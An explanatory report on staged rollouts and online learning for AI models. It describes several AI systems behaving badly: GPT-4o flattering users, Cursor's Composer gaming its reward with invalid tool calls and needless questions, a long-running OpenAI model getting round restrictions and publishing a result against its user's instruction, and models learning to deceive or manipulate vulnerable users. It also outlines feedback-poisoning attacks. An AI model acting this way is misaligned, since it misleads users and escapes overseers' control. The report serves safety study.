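In a shadow test, the operator copies real requests to the new version and discards its answers, so a harmful answer reaches nobody. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a handbook for engineers who run large services, calls this traffic teeing and warns that the two versions can influence each other if they share stored data. With a chatbot, people write each message in response to the old version's replies, so the copied messages soon stop fitting what the new version said. A shadow test therefore can't show how the new version would flatter someone over fifty messages.

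A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version for a limited time and compares its results with those of the old version, called the control. In Google's example, 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails on 20% of requests. The overall failure rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which operators could mistake for noise, so they need to measure each version separately. Google also advises against comparing the service before and after a release, because use varies from day to day.

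*Canary analysis* (2018) describes Google's automatic comparison service, which checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, but not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. An operator with a safety limit also has to check the canary against that limit, because the control may itself be unsafe.

Microsoft runs an A/B test at every stage of some rollouts. In *Safe Velocity*, Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) call the successive groups of users "rings" and give typical figures for each.

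| Ring | Users | Time in the ring | Change in key measures it aims to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Up to several hundred | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | About 1% to 3% |
| Everyone else | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% |

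Without a randomly chosen control group, a staged rollout can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more, in any ring. Xia and colleagues examined several hundred rollouts in Microsoft Office. In the two employee rings, 35% of rollouts significantly changed a "guardrail" measure, such as the rate of crashes. The change showed within three days in 79% of those cases and within seven days in the rest. About 30% of rollouts in the two outer rings also changed a guardrail measure, so the employee rings had not revealed every effect.

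The outer rings help partly because their users are more varied. When Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android, most of the volunteers who commented liked it. But measured engagement rose only among people who edited documents, about 30% of users, and fell among those who only read them, so Microsoft redesigned the feature.

### Soak periods, stopping rules and rollback

A soak period is a minimum wait at one stage before the next begins. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* gives Amazon's typical waits as at least one hour after the new code reaches a first machine, 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. The system can also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain kind.

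These periods work for catching faults that appear quickly and often. At a service with 100 million conversations a day, a one-hour stage with 1% of traffic covers about 42,000 conversations. If a change adds one harmful answer per 100,000 conversations, the hour has a 66% chance of containing none. An hour would also have been too short to reveal the Claude Code bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour.

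A stopping rule sets in advance which results will end a stage. Netflix engineers used to repeat ordinary significance tests during a canary and got too many false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a replacement designed for continuous monitoring. The new test stops the canary when the data show a difference, or when they rule out any difference larger than a preset tolerance. It compares the whole range of results instead of the averages, because a delay that mostly affects people with slow connections may hardly change the average.

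In one canary, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that films were starting more slowly. In another, a bug stopped playback on some devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old method would have needed 30 minutes or more. These faults affected many sessions, and a computer can count them exactly. So an AI operator can expect similar speed for crashes and error messages, but not for rare bad advice.

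Rollback is fastest when the old version is still running. In a blue/green deployment, the operator keeps two complete copies of the service and switches traffic between them. Google notes that this takes twice the resources.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small update without a staged rollout. The update contained only configuration data, but it crashed the computers by making the company's software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Four earlier updates had worked as expected because they accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's *Falcon content update preliminary post incident report* lists previous successes among the reasons for trusting the new update. Withdrawing the update did not restart computers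 that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected software's installations were online again.

CrowdStrike has since added canary tests, rings, soak periods and rollback for such updates. Microsoft's cloud service Azure stages configuration changes as well as code, according to the company's *Advancing safe deployment practices*. AI operators have the same reason to stage edits to prompts and defaults. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

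### How much harm gets through

The expected harm from a faulty change is

H = N × s × r × t,

where N is the number of conversations per day, s the share exposed to the change, r the added rate of harm and t the number of days until the operator reverses it. With 100 million conversations a day, 1% exposure, one added harm per 100,000 conversations and one day,

H = 100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 × 1 = 10 cases.

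A full release would cause 1,000 cases a day.

The formula makes it look as though cutting the share to a tenth always cuts the harm to a tenth. But a smaller share also takes longer to produce enough evidence, so t depends on s. Suppose the operator needs n conversations with the new version to detect the fault, and then d more days to confirm and reverse it. The time until reversal is n/(Ns) + d, which gives

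H = rn + Nsrd.

The first term is the harm that occurs while the evidence accumulates, which is the same for every share. The second is the harm during the delay afterwards, which grows with the share. If the old version already causes one harm per 100,000 conversations, detecting an increase to two per 100,000 takes about 2.4 million conversations per version. The table assumes a delay of one day.

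| Share exposed | Days until reversal | Expected added harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 | 34 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 124 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 524 |

Staging therefore reduces the harm that occurs while the operator responds to a detected fault much more than the harm that occurs before detection. At a 1% share, most of the harm occurs before it is statistically detectable, and the operator can reduce that portion only by measuring better or by finding the fault before release. If the operator never detects the fault, the rollout proceeds to 100% and staging only delays the harm.

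The formula also counts every case equally and assumes that harm follows soon after the conversation. Neither assumption held for ChatGPT in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

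An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the honest answer gets the higher total only if the thumbs signal's weight is below 0.5. Raising that weight from 0.45 to 0.55 would therefore make training favour flattery over honesty.

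Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one candidate, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

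The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly wrong, but says that nobody in hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI let the favourable test results outweigh the testers' unease.

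OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. It then monitored early use for two days. Users complained at once. When one user asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to quickly reduce the model's flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

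The prompt may have contributed to the fault. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted both versions of the prompt. The earlier version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", which the later version replaced with an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned Goldman that telling a model not to flatter may only teach it not to flatter when people would notice.

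The rollback did not remove the problem either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had publicly blamed "the last couple of" updates.

### What a slower rollout would have caught

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update in stages, but they were so short that it did its main monitoring after everyone had the update. If it had held the new version at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million people would have had it, probably enough to produce the same kind of public complaints. OpenAI could then have reversed the change after it had reached about one-twentieth as many people. Those users might not have complained, though, because a small number of users had already tried the new version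 in the A/B test without raising an alarm.

Waiting longer for the A/B test's measures would not have helped. The test counted users' approval and daily return as success, and flattery can increase both, so a stopping rule based on them would not have been triggered. The control version was also sycophantic, which made it a weak standard for comparison.

In the Word test, measurements corrected a misleading impression from users' comments, whereas with GPT-4o the testers' impressions were right and the measurements were misleading. An operator therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and a rule that either can stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy and, for some updates, an earlier test phase with volunteers.

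Slow harms are harder to catch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Of these, nine ended up in hospital and three died. We can't tell from such reports how many crises the chatbot caused, or which version was responsible, but some of these people had used it for weeks or months. A soak period of a few days would end before such a harm became visible.

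OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Later in 2025, the company analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a 10% relative increase in that share would take about 2.4 million users per version, by the formula used for other rare outcomes. A service with 800 million weekly users has enough people for this comparison, but the company also has to measure the outcome and wait long enough for it to develop.

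Engagement is a poor substitute for measuring how a change affects users' wellbeing. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people use it more, but a test in which more use counts as success could still favour a version that makes vulnerable people worse off.

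### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later episode that went better. The model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, was designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave access to a limited group inside the company and monitored the model's actions. Earlier models had given up when they met a technical restriction, but this one sometimes kept trying and found ways around it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but led to results that nobody would have approved. The company's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour.

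OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. Staff judged the ones the safeguards missed to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

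The replay is modest evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed, and the model does not always repeat its actions. The pause is more impressive. It worked because the first audience was small and staff could see what the model was doing and had the authority to stop it. The fault also did not improve any measure of success, whereas flattery had increased the rate at which users returned each day.

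Even so, the model affected people outside the limited group of users. It once published a research result outside the company, although its user had told it to share the result only internally. Staff quickly withdrew the publication, but other researchers had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it. This did no obvious damage, but the disclosure couldn't be undone. When a model acts on the outside world, a fault can affect many more people than the users exposed to it.

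### The dispute over learning through deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, learns from how people use them and improves the safeguards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI becomes more useful through a series of steps, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt. The episode with the long-running model supports the argument for learning from use, because use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. But that release was internal, so it is weaker evidence for learning from public use.

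Critics dispute how far the argument extends. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), the governance researcher Robert Trager says that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubts that successive OpenAI systems are similar enough. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objects to requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company stops releasing models. When harms are rare, a fault can be serious long before the evidence for it is overwhelming.

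Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Users in an A/B test usually don't know which version they have, and the ten expected cases in the earlier calculation are people who never agreed to bear the risk for everyone else. A company can reply that releasing a change to everyone at once would expose more people, also without their consent. That is a good defence of staging a release, but not of releasing a change the company has reason to think unsafe.

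Asking for volunteers meets part of the objection, but volunteers differ from other users. Microsoft's early groups attract enthusiasts and developers, and may include few of the people whom a flattering chatbot would harm. An operator could start with informed volunteers to find the obvious faults, then use a random sample of users to find the rest, with stricter monitoring and a quick way to opt out.

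Irreversible harm is the hardest case for learning through deployment. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), an essay from an institute that studies extreme risks from AI, argues that nobody is obliged to run an experiment that might kill everyone in order to learn the result. It says that a company building a system with that risk should have to show that the system is safe. Readers can accept this point about method without sharing the essay's view of how likely extinction is. Staged rollout limits losses by stopping after a few harms have occurred, so it doesn't help if the first harm is already intolerable.

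OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Neither statement gives a measurable threshold for making these changes.

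*Staged release* suggests that staging adds little when a new model is only slightly more capable than existing ones, or when a company already tests thoroughly, leaves a safety margin and monitors misuse. Its author thought that no company yet did all three very well, and that staging would matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. For such dangers, the most useful stage is a release to a few closely monitored users with restricted tools, because a random 1% of the public could include someone who intends to cause a catastrophe.

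## Online learning: retraining a model on its own users' reactions

In online learning, the operator repeatedly retrains a deployed model on data from its current use, releases the result, and collects data from the new version for the next round. Users' reactions determine the change itself, whereas in a staged rollout people choose the change and then use the first users' reactions to decide whether to keep it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) contrasts online learning with normal practice, in which a model does not learn from the tasks it is given after release.

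Most companies retrain their models periodically, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and their staff choose and test the changes in each update. In online learning, a new version follows within hours or days, so staff have little time to do this.

A system can also learn from its users without changing its weights if its software saves notes and shows them to the model later. An operator can read these notes and delete bad ones. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from feedback with frozen weights. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), an improvement that depends on feedback in the model's context disappears once the feedback is removed. A change to the weights lasts and affects everyone who uses the model. The same paper warns that a user's comment may apply only to some tasks. A model trained on a programmer's request for a shorter answer could start giving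 short answers to people who need long ones.

EVOP is also a way of learning from production, but people plan the changes to a few named settings and decide which to keep. In online learning, an algorithm adjusts billions of weights in whatever direction raises the reward. Engineers then have to test the model to find out what changed, whereas an EVOP committee that has raised a reactor's temperature already knows.

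### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first used online learning for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

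0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrains it on live use:

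1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. A training algorithm calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. The new version takes a set of evaluations. One is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the evaluations show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and the loop starts again.

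One round takes about five hours. Rounds are kept short because the algorithm estimates which of the current model's actions earn more reward, which requires examples from that model rather than an older one. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

This need for fresh data conflicts with the soak periods of a staged rollout. If every version had to wait three days before the next, Cursor could complete only one round in the time it now has for 14. The fast loop learns well from quick reactions, and most of Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit. It learns much less from a security flaw that someone discovers after 30 days, because as many as 144 newer versions may have replaced the one that wrote the code.

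The evaluations before release are the main safeguard against a bad round. The phrase "no significant regressions" still allows small ones. If staff check only for a statistically detectable drop, a non-inferiority test would give more protection, but it would need enough tasks to give a conclusive result within the five hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test.

| Measure | Change |
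|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewarded, so they are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that the code improved. In November 2026 the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer, so it is unclear whether Cursor still runs the loop.

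### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

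In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the editing rate began to fall steeply. Engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function.

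Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing earns zero. That suits Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. It suits Composer less well, because a user who asks for a bug fix still has the bug if Composer doesn't attempt one.

The questions could also have raised one of the measures in the A/B test, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 tasks are easy and users keep 90% of the edits, while 20 are hard and users keep half. If the model makes an edit for every task, users keep 82% of its edits. If it asks a question on every hard task instead, users keep 72 of 80 edits, or 90%, although the model has done less work. An operator should therefore report how often the model makes an edit alongside how often users keep the edit.

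### Whether real users catch reward hacking

Cursor argues that online learning makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they react badly to cheating, and their reactions help reveal problems that developers can fix.

Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulation to get a better reward. Training on real use removes that difference. Programmers are also unusually good judges of the model's output because they can run the code.

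But Composer's own hacks are poor evidence for the claim. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor's software discarded those examples, so the dislike did not affect training. Engineers found the needless questions through monitoring. Cursor also argues that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but a reward hack is by definition a case in which it doesn't.

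Meta tested the claim more directly, on its general chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights that differed only in how much the hearts counted. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

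| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Real users still gave the version with the most weight on hearts more hearts than either of the others, and the researchers found the problem by reading replies.

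Part of the 28% increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which many people may sincerely prefer. The increase is also small in absolute terms, at 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, because users give hearts to only about one message in 1,000. For the middle version, the 95% interval runs from below 1% to almost 19%, and the true uncertainty is larger because Han and colleagues assigned whole users to versions but treated prompts as independent. Still, the experiment refutes the general rule that real users expose reward hacking. They do so when they can recognise bad work and the reward reflects their displeasure. A crash meets both conditions, but users can't recognise a hidden security flaw, and they didn't recognise much of the flattery that thumbs-up ratings had encouraged in GPT-4o as bad work.

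Harm to a small group is even harder to see in users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that a failed travel booking had succeeded, because the simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the failure. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted it to.

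The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users open to such manipulation and put hints of gullibility in those users' profiles. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before training. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though in some settings the trained model then learned subtler manipulation.

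These users were programs that the researchers designed to reward harmful answers. Real people may give fewer such rewards or weaker hints, so the study can't be used to estimate how often a commercial chatbot would learn this. It does show that good average ratings don't guarantee that every group of users is safe.

### Limiting each update

Developers usually try to stop a model from chasing reward too far by penalising changes in its answers. Let π(y) be the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to some prompt, and π₀(y) the probability that a reference model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart they are:

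KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. In practice the software estimates the penalty token by token, from the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities.

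Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. Changing these rates to 80% and 20% gives a KL divergence from the reference of 0.04, while changing them to 50% and 50% gives 0.51. If the KL penalty's weight, β, is 1, training will move the model to the 50% split only if that raises the average reward by more than 0.51.

KL measures change in behaviour directly, unlike the distance between two sets of weights, but it averages over prompts. If the rate at which a model manipulates a particular 2% of its users rises from 1% to 99%, the KL for those users is 4.5, but the average over all users is only 0.09. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, likewise warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

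The choice of reference model matters as much as the size of β. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most often use the instruction-tuned model they started from, but they can also use a checkpoint saved earlier in the same training run. In online learning, the reference could be a version that people have approved, or the latest release at each round.

For a given reward r, the objective is maximized when π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Suppose the reference flatters 1% of the time, a flattering answer earns 0.1 more reward than an honest one, and β is 0.1. One full round of training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e, which raises its rate from 1% to about 2.7%. Further rounds change nothing if the reference stays fixed, but if it is replaced by the newly trained model after each round, every round multiplies the odds by e again.

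| Rounds | Flattery, fixed reference | Flattery, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

No round in the last column has a KL above 0.13, but after ten rounds the KL from the original model is 4.6. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) proves the general result that repeated rounds with a moving reference are equivalent to one round against the first reference with a weaker penalty. In this example, ten rounds are equivalent to dividing β by ten. At Cursor's pace, ten rounds take about two days.

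A moving reference limits how fast a model changes but not how far it eventually drifts, which requires a fixed reference. Developers still have good reasons to use a moving one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty against an old reference can dominate training until the model almost stops improving, and it avoids this by periodically resetting the reference to a recent version. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference to keep a model from abruptly forgetting how to reason while it learns to be brief. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which covers image generators, reports that a fixed reference restrains reward hacking but slows learning.

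Resetting can also make the reward more reliable. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets led a summarising model towards answers that the reward model scored more accurately, and where small changes affected the reward less. They got even better results by dropping the KL penalty and penalising steep gradients directly. They also note that some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty when a rule can check the answer.

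These results concern how well a model learns a task, but a company may instead want to keep a deployed system near an approved version. For that purpose, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, offers safer advice, which is to keep the original reference and to raise β or stop training earlier if the model drifts from it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company uses KL in its simulated training, but its account of the live loop mentions neither a KL penalty nor a reference.

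### When a higher reward means a worse result

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the measured reward after the intended result has begun to get worse. Measuring it is expensive because people have to judge the true quality of answers throughout training. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies, and then trained language models to score well on a proxy.

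The proxy's score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the true score followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and all the gain has gone at d = e^(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when the KL is 7.4 and returns to its starting value when the KL is 55. An operator who watched only the proxy would see steady progress the whole way.

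Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, held up better under optimization. At any given KL divergence, models trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same true score, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It can keep a model from going too far only if the operator knows where the limit is. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

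The experiment also gives a reason for online learning. If the operator collects fresh judgements and trains a new proxy k times, the formula predicts a true score higher by b · d · ln k. In the example, reaching a KL of 55 in four rounds would give a final score of 5.1 instead of 0. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) takes this approach, retraining its proxy every few hundred steps on new grades from a stronger model.

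Fresh data corrects a proxy that no longer predicts people's ratings, but it doesn't close the gap between those ratings and what people really want. Gao and colleagues list that gap as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their experiment left out. If users reward flattery, a proxy retrained on newer ratings will only predict their taste for it more accurately.

Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the reward climbs while results on a held-out evaluation fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that researchers have often taken the proxy as given and not asked how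 far a particular amount of preference data allows a model to move. An operator planning an online loop needs either to know that limit or to stop the loop when results fall on an evaluation that plays no part in the reward.

### Learning to please the grader

Reward hacks can come from narrow habits, such as saying goodbye. A model might also learn more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Both are hard to distinguish from honest work, because a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

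*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) describes a way to separate them. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although they could complete the task only by using it.

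They applied this to saved versions from one of OpenAI's training runs for o3, a reasoning model. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The team also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured four versions on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Training made much less difference when the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict.

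The versions had received no safety training, so these rates don't apply to the o3 that the public used. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues checked other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the pattern.

The rewards in this run came from automatic graders rather than live users, so it is indirect evidence about online learning. Still, a loop like Cursor's adds more reinforcement learning every few hours, and evaluations of the resulting model are less informative if it behaves well in them because it expects good behaviour to score well. Leaving a hack in place may also do more harm than the hack itself. When the team tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests, the grader's influence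 on an unrelated style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised that influence only from 2 points to 15.

### Users who manipulate the training

Users may also act in bad faith. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, and withdrew it within a day after users led it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Some users had told it to repeat their words, so Tay is only partly an example of learning.

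Attackers can also manipulate a model less visibly, through ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a user with no special access could change what a model tells everyone after its next round of training, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. In experiments on small open models, a few hundred malicious interactions were enough to teach a model false facts, make it spread invented financial news, or make it more likely to write insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an evaluation of overall ability would not have revealed the attack.

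The researchers simulated the feedback system. In their main experiments, one in ten training examples was malicious, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular service. They cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If that holds for ratings, having mostly honest users protects a large service less than its operators might expect.

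Repeated training can strengthen the effect of manipulated feedback. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studied attackers who planted examples directly in the preference data, which ordinary users can't do. After three rounds of training on the highest-scoring answers, some models gave the attackers' preferred response to at least 95% of test prompts.

An operator can limit how much any one account contributes to a training round, although this helps less against someone with many accounts. It can also hold back feedback that would teach the model a new fact, and let ratings affect only things like tone and length until a person has checked the rest. A five-hour loop leaves little time for that check. Cursor's reward is harder to fake than a thumbs-up because it depends partly on whether edits stay in someone's code, but an attacker can keep bad code in a project that nobody uses.

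## Many small changes: cumulative drift and approval in advance

The fifth premise of the argument for small steps is that a series of safe steps ends somewhere safe. This holds if the operator measures every version against the same absolute limit. Many operators instead compare each new version with the one it replaces, which is easier but lets losses accumulate. If each release may score one point below its predecessor, ten releases can lose ten points in total while passing every check.

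### Biocreep

Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. Researchers often compare a new drug with an existing one because it would be wrong to give sick patients a placebo. In a non-inferiority test, the new drug passes if the trial shows that it is worse by less than a set margin, and it can then serve as the comparison drug in the next trial. Suppose the first drug cures 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo would, and the margin is 5 points. Four successors, each slightly less than 5 points worse than the one before, could all pass large trials, and the last would be barely better than a placebo.

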